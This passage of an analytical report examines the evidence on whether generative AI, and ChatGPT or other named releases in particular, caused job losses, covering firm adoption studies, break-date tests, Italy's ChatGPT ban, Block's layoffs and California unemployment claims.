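The workplace comparison is therefore between more and less use. In a rough calculation, encouragement raises the share of workers who have ever used a chatbot by 35 to 52 percentage points. If the effect on hours is proportional to that share, then with a limit of 2 percent, hours could still fall by 4 to 6 percent when a workplace goes from no users to all users. If only daily use matters, they could fall by 10 to 18 percent.

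Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask how much of the time saved by AI could have turned into lost jobs without contradicting the null results. The Danish early-career estimate is consistent with up to about a third, assuming that only young workers lose jobs and that all users save the same amount of time. Their own estimates, which compare exposed with less exposed occupations in American household data, cannot rule out that all of the saved time turned into lost jobs. American workers report saving only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, so even a loss that large would be hard to detect.

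### Firms that advertise for AI staff

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about junior jobs. They use Revelio Labs' data on online career profiles and job adverts for 281,111 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. The 10,433 adopters make up only 3.7 percent of the firms but account for 16 percent of employment in the data.

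The main comparison in the May 2026 version treats every firm that adopted by March 2025 as an adopter throughout, rather than from its own adoption date. Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to the end of 2022, then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms over six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

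A separate event study uses the quarter of each firm's first integrator advert as its adoption date and applies Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. Junior employment does not differ significantly in the eight quarters before adoption. It starts to fall about two quarters after adoption and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters.

These two results are hard to reconcile. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advert, so fewer than 5 percent of the eventual adopters had done so when the decline began. If each firm had followed the path in the event study, the average adopter would have lost about 1 percent of its junior jobs by mid-2024, rather than 9 percent, because most had adopted less than a year earlier or had not yet adopted. If late adopters were already losing junior staff in 2023, the event study's leads should also slope downwards.

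Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring early because they expected AI to take over the work. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which is consistent with that explanation. But an outside shock to the kind of firm that later hires AI specialists would also reduce junior hiring before adoption. Adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half are in information or professional services.

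Hosseini and Lichtinger test one such shock, unexpected changes in monetary policy, and find that junior employment at these firms was no more sensitive to it than at other firms between 2015 and 2021. This is useful evidence against interest rates as the explanation, although the rate rises of 2022 and 2023 were much larger than any in those years. They also compare junior with senior staff in the same firm, which removes shocks that hit the whole firm equally, and still find that junior employment fell by about 9 percent relative to senior employment.

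The loss of junior jobs at adopting firms came from weaker hiring, since departures of junior staff also fell. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that junior hires fell by four per firm per quarter, or about 80 percent. That percentage is relative to average junior hiring across all firms, most of which are small. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so for them the fall is closer to 25 percent.

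### Firms that pay for AI

Spending records show more directly when a firm started using AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, link payments through Ramp to Revelio's workforce data for 21,559 American firms. They date adoption to the first month of the earliest three-month run in which a firm spent at least $100 a month on AI. They divide adopters by spending per employee in those three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month per employee and the others about $3.

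Before adoption, the typical adopter's headcount was growing by 6.0 percent a year and the typical never-adopter's by 1.6 percent. If those rates had continued for two years, adopters' headcount would have grown about 9 percentage points more than never-adopters', even with no effect from AI. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare adopters with firms in the same spending group that adopted later.

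| Change in total headcount after adoption | Low spenders | High spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with later adopters | −0.6%, not significant | +10.2% |
| Significant leads | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Compared with never-adopters | +6.5% | +12.6% |
| Significant leads | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Among high spenders, entry-level employment rose by 12.0 percent relative to later adopters. Low spenders showed no significant change relative to later adopters, although they appeared to grow by 6.5 percent when measured against a different comparison group.

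Three of the 11 leads for high spenders are significant, which is a warning sign, though errors in neighbouring leads tend to be correlated. The later estimates are also suspiciously large. Headcount is about 32 percent higher after 18 months and 57 percent higher after 24, although few firms contribute to the 24-month figure. Tools costing $34 a month per employee seem unlikely to have caused growth on that scale. High spenders average only 27 employees, and a third of all adopters have venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of never-adopters. The analysis adjusts for sector but not for funding, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a new investment round.

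Sorting firms by spending per employee may add to the problem. Suppose several firms each spend $600 a month on AI, and their headcounts move up and down between 20 and 30. With a cut-off of $25 per employee, a firm counts as a high spender only if it adopts when it has few staff. An early adopter in this group will tend to grow afterwards because it started from a low point, while a later adopter, serving as the comparison until it adopts, will tend to shrink towards its own low point. Both movements would make AI look better for jobs than it is, by an amount nobody has measured.

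Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. That may be good advice even if AI is not the reason those employers are growing.

### Why the studies disagree

The two American studies use employment data from the same supplier and define junior jobs as the same two lowest seniority levels, so the outcome measure explains little of the difference between their results. But they cover very different firms.

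| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and end of data | Denmark, December 2024 | United States, March 2025 | United States, February 2026 |
| Sign of adoption | Worker uses chatbots, or employer encourages it | Advert for an AI integrator | Three months of AI spending |
| Adopters | 43% of workplaces encourage use | 3.7% of firms | 26% of firms |
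| Event date | ChatGPT's release | Start of 2023, or first advert | First month of sustained spending |
| Junior jobs | No detectable change | −8 to −9% | +12% at high spenders, no clear change at low spenders |

Firm size may explain much of the disagreement. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey of executives, larger companies mostly expected AI to reduce routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones mostly expected to add technical staff. The firms that advertise for integrators are mostly large, and the high spenders on Ramp are mostly small. Ramp's low spenders, which average 193 employees, look somewhat more like the firms that advertise for integrators. The entry-level share of their workforce fell by half a percentage point, though the number of entry-level staff did not change significantly.

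The Danish result may differ because encouragement is a much smaller step than hiring someone to redesign the firm's work. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even at workplaces that combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training. The Danish data also end earlier, and two years may be too short for firms to reorganise.

No measure of adoption captures all use. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, surveys of American workers put AI use at 35 to 40 percent when the main survey of firms put adoption at 5 to 7 percent. The gap came mostly from how the questions were asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that by the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison group must therefore include many firms that use AI.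 If AI cut junior jobs by 10 percent at every firm that used it, and 18 percent of the comparison firms used it, their study would find a fall of only about 8 percent.

### Firms that have not adopted

AI can also change employment at firms that do not use it. When adopters win customers from their competitors, for example, jobs can move from one firm to another. This distorts the comparison between adopters and non-adopters, just as workers moving between occupations distorts a comparison of occupations. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) cites research by Hampole and colleagues in which growth at adopting firms offsets much of the work that AI takes over. The effect on total employment depends partly on whether those firms grew at their competitors' expense.

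Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small in Denmark. Adopters can affect other firms' employment only by changing their own hiring or pay, and they changed neither. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in the country also stayed at about 20 percent, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

That reasoning does not cover anticipation. An employer that stops recruiting graduates because it expects AI to do their work next year has not yet adopted AI. If adopters and non-adopters both do this, the comparison shows no effect, and Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such hiring freezes could explain the Danish decline in early-career jobs. In the Ramp study, hiring freezes before adoption would make adoption appear to increase employment. If later adopters' headcount falls by 5 percent before they adopt, an early adopter with a stable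 headcount appears to have grown by about 5 percent.

### What adoption dates imply about a release

If ChatGPT's release reduced junior employment because firms started using chatbots, most of the losses should be at firms that use them. In Denmark they were not, which is the best evidence so far against that explanation, at least up to the end of 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results support the explanation for large American firms, but the decline began before most of those firms had advertised for AI staff, so it cannot be an effect of the work those staff did.

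Like the comparisons based on exposure scores, these designs miss any effect ChatGPT had equally on both groups, for instance through news coverage, investors' expectations or students' choice of subject.

The results are also mostly about chatbots. Newer AI agents can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* reports that exposure to agents predicts slower growth in job adverts, even after controlling for older exposure scores. A firm that adopted a chatbot in 2023 and an agent in 2026 has at least two adoption dates, but the usual definition records only the first.

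## From a date to one named release

Suppose better data showed that employment in exposed jobs fell suddenly in early 2023, with flat leads and no outside shock to explain it. Generative AI would then be the likely cause, but any of several products could have caused the fall, because AI companies launched so many that winter and spring.

### Crowded releases

These are the main launches of text-based AI from November 2022 to August 2023:

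| Quarter | Launches |
|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | ChatGPT (30 November) |
| January–March 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chat (7 February); Meta's LLaMA, for researchers (24 February); ChatGPT's model for software developers (1 March); GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude (both 14 March); Google's Bard in the United States and United Kingdom (21 March) |
| April–June 2023 | Bard in most other countries (10 May); ChatGPT's iPhone app (18 May) |
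| July–August 2023 | Claude 2 (11 July); Bard in the European Union (13 July); Meta's Llama 2 (18 July); ChatGPT Enterprise, for companies (28 August) |

ChatGPT was the only launch in the last quarter of 2022, but it came out a month before the quarter ended. The first full quarter after its release contains six more launches, four of them in the first three weeks of March. A quarterly event study estimates one coefficient for that quarter, which combines the effects of all seven launches.

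Monthly data are of limited help in telling one release from another, because firms adopt AI gradually. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put business adoption at under 10 percent in 2022 and over 50 percent by February 2026. Suppose ChatGPT reduced exposed employment by 0.4 points a month from December 2022, or 17.2 points by June 2026. If GPT-4 caused the fall instead, starting in April 2023, a decline of 0.44 points a month would give the same total. The two paths never differ by more than 1.6 points. The payroll study's estimate for the whole period has a standard error of 3.6 points. Errors over a few months are probably smaller, but a 1.6-point difference would still be hard to detect.

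Researchers could also separate the effects of two products that threatened different workers, as image generators and chatbots did in freelance markets. Exposure scores are of little use for separating rival chatbots, because the 2023 ratings record whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and the answer is nearly always the same for ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, note that those ratings reflect what models could do in early 2023, so the ratings cannot identify the jobs that a later model was the first to threaten. Hyman and colleagues date their comparison from the release of ChatGPT but measure exposure partly by how people use Claude. That is reasonable for studying generative AI in general, but not for attributing job losses to OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

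### Searching for the break date

Testing only for a break in November 2022 cannot show whether another month, such as March 2023, fits better. The econometrician Donald Andrews published a test in 1993 that searches for the date instead. The analyst splits the series at one candidate month, tests whether the average differs between the two sides, and repeats this for every month except those near the ends. The test statistic is the largest of these results.

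Like the sup-t test for leads, this test needs a stricter cut-off because it uses the largest of many results. For a change in one average, the 5 percent cut-off is about 8.7 if the analyst leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the months, compared with 3.84 for a date chosen beforehand. Someone who picks November 2022 because the chart seems to bend there and uses 3.84 will find too many breaks.

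Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their method finds the set of dates that gives the smallest sum of squared errors, and adds another break only if it improves the fit by more than chance would. This matters for AI studies because the largest break in most employment series since 2018 is the pandemic, and a search for a single break would probably find only that one.

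An estimated date also needs a confidence interval. For a sudden step of size δ in a series with independent monthly noise of standard deviation σ, an approximation by Bai gives a 95 percent interval of about

estimated date ± 11 × (σ / δ)² months

If the step is 2 points and the noise is 1 point, the interval is roughly three months either way. If the estimated break is in January 2023, the true break could be anywhere from October 2022 to April 2023, a range that includes the release of ChatGPT and all six launches of the next quarter. A step of 4 points would narrow the interval to less than a month either way, and a step of 1 point would widen it to 11 months, enough to cover every launch in the table.

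When an effect is gradual, a search for a single step can also point to the wrong release. Suppose the gap between exposed and other workers is flat for the 12 months to November 2022 and then widens steadily for 12 months, with no noise. The search puts the break at the end of March 2023, because the best-fitting step falls partway along the slope. GPT-4 was released that month, but the decline began with ChatGPT. A search for a change in slope would find the right month here, though in noisy data such a change is harder to date than a step.

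A simpler check is to repeat the comparison with a placebo release date, when there should be no effect. In the invented example from earlier sections, simple difference-in-differences gives the same −6 points if the analyst moves the release to the second, third, fifth or sixth quarter, so the estimate is not specific to the real date. The analyst should choose a placebo date before the real release and drop all data from after the real release, because otherwise the real effect will contaminate the placebo estimate.

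Different records on AI and jobs would probably give different break dates. Adverts for exposed jobs began to fall in spring 2022, hiring of young people fell around ChatGPT's release, and the payroll decline within firms became significant only in 2024.

### If a rival had launched instead

Even a perfectly dated break would leave open what would have happened without the product. Suppose OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, but a rival had launched a similar chatbot two months later, with the same effect on employers. If the losses grow by r points a month and the rival would have arrived d months later, then after t months

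contribution of the release = r × t − r × (t − d) = r × d

The payroll gap for young workers widened by 17.9 points in 43 months, or about 0.4 points a month. If AI caused all of that widening, ChatGPT's own contribution would be 0.4 points a month × 2 months = 0.8 points, and it would stay at 0.8 however long the decline continued.

| World without ChatGPT | Loss by June 2026 in that world | ChatGPT's contribution |
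|---|---|---|
| Similar product two months later | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| Similar product a year later | 12.4 | 4.8 |
| Similar product two months later, but a slower decline of 0.3 points a month | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| No similar product | 0 | 17.2 |

If the decline eventually stops, a release that only came before similar ones has no long-run effect on employment. Suppose employment would settle 20 points lower with or without the release. The release then brought that loss forward by two months, which hurt the people who lost work in those months.

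The delay is hard to estimate. Claude and Bard both arrived less than four months after ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's success may have made their developers hurry. But Anthropic has said that it trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it, so at least one company could have launched a chatbot without waiting for OpenAI. ChatGPT may also have sped up the whole industry by attracting investment and attention. The third row of the table shows that even a modest change in the industry's pace matters more than the two-month head start.

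The effects of single releases also need not add up to the total. If a close substitute for each chatbot would have arrived two months later, each release might be responsible for only 0.8 points, while generative AI as a whole was responsible for all 17.2. A company can therefore truthfully say that its product made little difference, even if the technology had a large effect.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

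A ban on one product comes closer to the right comparison, because it removes that product and leaves its rivals in place. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned four weeks later. Two research teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) attracted attention because it found that software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Those users' total activity did not fall. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this early analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France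 and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no significant effect on overall output, although its estimate cannot rule out a fall of about 4 percent in the chance that a user produced something on a given day. For less experienced users, that chance rose by 8 or 9 percent, which would mean that ChatGPT had been reducing their output.

Kreitmeir and Raschky tested whether their results were specific to the date of Italy's ChatGPT ban by repeating the analysis with two placebo dates, one a week before the ban and one in the week before Easter 2022. The estimated effects for the placebo dates were mostly small and statistically insignificant.

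In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that output in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, and by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Part of the disagreement may come from the longer window and from measuring how much each user produced rather than whether they produced anything. Neither difference obviously explains why the two studies found opposite effects on beginners.

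None of the leads in Bonabi and colleagues' event study is statistically significant, but the two earliest are about +6 percent, as large as the effect. Italian output was drifting down, relative to the other countries, before the ban. Measured against only the last four weeks before the ban, the fall would be about 4 percent instead of 6.4. The fall was significant only in the first and fourth weeks of the ban, and the fourth week contained a Tuesday holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues control for the number of working days, but that would not account for people who also took the Monday off.

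The two teams also disagree about which rival chatbots Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had reached Italy, and they are right about Bard, which opened in the European Union only that July. If Italians had good substitutes, the ban's effect measures what ChatGPT added to them, which is the quantity needed to attribute an effect to one product. If they had none, it measures the effect of losing chatbots altogether. Everyone could still use GitHub Copilot, but Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not, so few people seem to have switched to it. Many Italians also got around the ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for software that hides a user's location.

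Both studies measure code rather than jobs, and a ban this short could hardly have changed employment. The Garante's notice *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April to have the ban lifted. An Italian employer who had stopped recruiting junior programmers because of ChatGPT had no reason to resume because of a ban that might end within weeks.

### Other ways to isolate a product

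Some countries, including China and Russia, have never had legal access to ChatGPT, so researchers could compare their labour markets with others over several years. But legal access doesn't reliably indicate use. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT's writing style in the summaries of scientific preprints. It estimated that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT to help with about 22 percent of the summaries from China, compared with 11 percent from countries where it was legal. Scientists who need to publish in English have an unusually strong reason to get round a ban, so the difference may be smaller or reversed in other jobs.

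The relevant country may be the client's rather than the worker's. *AI and Jobs* found that American translators on a freelance platform lost about as much work after ChatGPT's release as translators elsewhere, probably because clients stopped buying. American web developers gained more than those elsewhere, perhaps because they had better access to ChatGPT. A national ban would therefore do little to protect translators whose clients are abroad.

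Outages remove one product everywhere, without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in company shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down, and fell more for companies that had just published news. This is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT in particular for professional work. But outages last only hours, which is too short for firms to hire analysts in response.

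Experiments can isolate a product for longer. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), some office workers received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email and documents, while comparable colleagues did not. Both groups could still use ChatGPT, so the experiment measures what Copilot added to the tools people already had. Workers with Copilot opened fewer emails individually, but the number they replied to changed by less than 2 percent. Large meetings increased only at the start, probably because companies were holding Copilot training sessions. A researcher running an event study without knowing about the training might have concluded that Copilot had lastingly changed how people meet.

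Usage records can show which product a worker used and when. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adds a line naming itself as co-author to the code it helps write, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses this mark to identify Claude Code users on GitHub. The mark gives each programmer an adoption date for one named product, which is much more specific than an exposure score. But programmers can switch off the mark, and those who choose Claude Code may differ from those who choose a rival. To study jobs, researchers would need to link these records to employment data and estimate what the same programmers would have done with the next best tool.

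### Choosing the measures in advance

A researcher who studies a release after the fact can choose among many exposure scores, age groups, outcomes and dates. Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, try to limit this freedom by setting up their measures before large effects appear. Their exposure score counts tasks that a language model could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work, and it gives more weight to tasks that people hand over completely. They use the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 percent with no exposure.

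Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022. They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point. It would therefore detect something like a recession for office workers, in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent, but not the 0.8 points that ChatGPT contributes in the two-month example, even if everyone who lost a job in that example became unemployed.

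They chose unemployment because it captures people who want work and cannot find it. That measure leaves out many graduates who never got a first job, so they also looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed occupations has been 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed ones, though this result is only just statistically significant. The entry rates for the two groups visibly diverge in 2024, more than a year after the release.

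Fixing the measures in advance makes such results more credible, especially because Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. But Massenkoff and McCrory plan to update the exposure score as people use Claude for more tasks. Unless they also keep reporting results for the original score, a later change in the results could come from the new score rather than the labour market. To test a named release, a researcher would also need to publish, before the launch, a prediction of which occupations the new product will affect more than existing products do, and how soon.

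### The average effect and one person's job

Someone who has lost a job usually wants to know why they lost it. An average effect cannot answer that. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 exposed workers would have lost their jobs this year without a release, and that 50 lose them with it. The average effect is 10 extra losses. If the release saved nobody's job, it caused 10 of the 50 losses, and the chance that it caused any particular one is

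(50 − 40) / 50 = 20 percent

The release may also have saved jobs, for instance by winning an employer new business. At the extreme, it could have saved all 40 people who would otherwise have lost their jobs and caused all 50 of the losses that happened. The average effect would still be 10, but the chance that the release caused any given person's job loss would be 100 percent. So even with a perfect estimate of the average, that chance could be anywhere between 20 and 100 percent, unless there is evidence about the person's employer.

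Conversely, AI can cause people to lose their jobs even when its average effect on employment is zero. For example, an employer may replace 200 people with a chatbot while its competitors hire 200 others. And when AI reduces hiring, as the payroll study suggests, the people it harms can't be identified, because nobody knows which applicants a firm would have hired.

### What employers say about their own cuts

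Employers know things about their own layoffs that no survey records, but they also have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that American employers linked about 21,000 job cuts to AI in November 2026, with more of them coming from outside the technology industry. That is a small part of the total, because the United States usually has more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals a month. The tally relies on employers' explanations, so it includes cuts that would have happened anyway and leaves out jobs that firms quietly decided not to fill.

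*90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said that AI had had no impact on employment. This is compatible with 21,000 job cuts in a month if a few large companies made most of them.

IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) lists Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank among employers rehiring after cutting jobs because of AI. In such cases, managers' beliefs about what AI could do caused the layoffs.

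### Block's 2026 layoffs

In February 2026 Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, announced it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just over 6,000. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Payments Dive, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". Few employers have blamed AI so directly for so large a cut. Dorsey credited "the tools we're building" rather than any outside release, but a critic could easily attribute the layoffs to whichever model had come out that month.

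The timing would give that critic some support. Three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. The cut then grew from at most 10 percent of staff to nearly 40 percent. Something may have changed in those weeks, or Block may have been planning the larger cut all along.

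The earlier plan also shows that some of the jobs were at risk anyway. If Block would have cut the full 10 percent without new AI tools, about 1,000 of the 4,000 losses have another explanation. The number may be higher, because Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Investors responded to the announcement by pushing the shares up more than 20 percent before the market opened (Kurtenbach, 2026), which gives any chief executive a reason to present a cut as a bet on AI.

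Blaming a named model would then require showing that Block could not have made the same cut with another one. That would be difficult because Block's own AI agent, Goose, can run on models from several companies. If one developer had delayed its release, Block could have used a competitor's model or waited a few weeks for the next one. Internal records could still provide the evidence, for example by showing that managers tested the new model on particular teams' work and then changed the list of layoffs. Without such records, Dorsey's letter is evidence that AI influenced the decision, but not that any one release did.

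### Official notices and unemployment claims

American law requires larger employers to give official notice of mass layoffs, usually 60 days ahead. These notices identify the date and place of a layoff much better than press reports do. Hyman and colleagues combined them with California's unemployment insurance claims.

Across the state, they found no surge in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. The most exposed group filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the rise is not statistically significant. The monthly updates have not changed this finding. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports that claims from the most exposed occupations fell slightly in October 2026, to about 49,800.

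Some groups did worse. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Part of the initial increase may be seasonal, because claims from exposed occupations normally rise in the middle of the year, as Hyman and colleagues note. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release, but claimants' average exposure there had started to rise several months earlier, which suggests that the technology slump was already under way. Hyman and colleagues think the slump is a less convincing explanation for claims that stayed high into 2026, but they do not attribute those claims to AI with confidence.

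They also tested whether a layoff caused by AI would show up in claims data. They chose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" cuts in 2024 and 2025 and took the layoff dates from the official notices. Claims from these employers' former staff had been steady at about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs. A disproportionate number of these claims came from people in highly exposed occupations. About 58 percent of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks.

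This shows that the data can detect a mass layoff at a company with many exposed workers. It does not show that AI caused the layoffs, because Hyman and colleagues chose the six employers partly for the reasons those employers gave for the cuts. A technology company that fired a thousand programmers after losing a big customer would produce the same jump. A useful placebo test would repeat the exercise with six similar companies that made cuts without mentioning AI. If their former staff were just as concentrated in exposed occupations, the jump would not be evidence that the first six employers were telling the truth.
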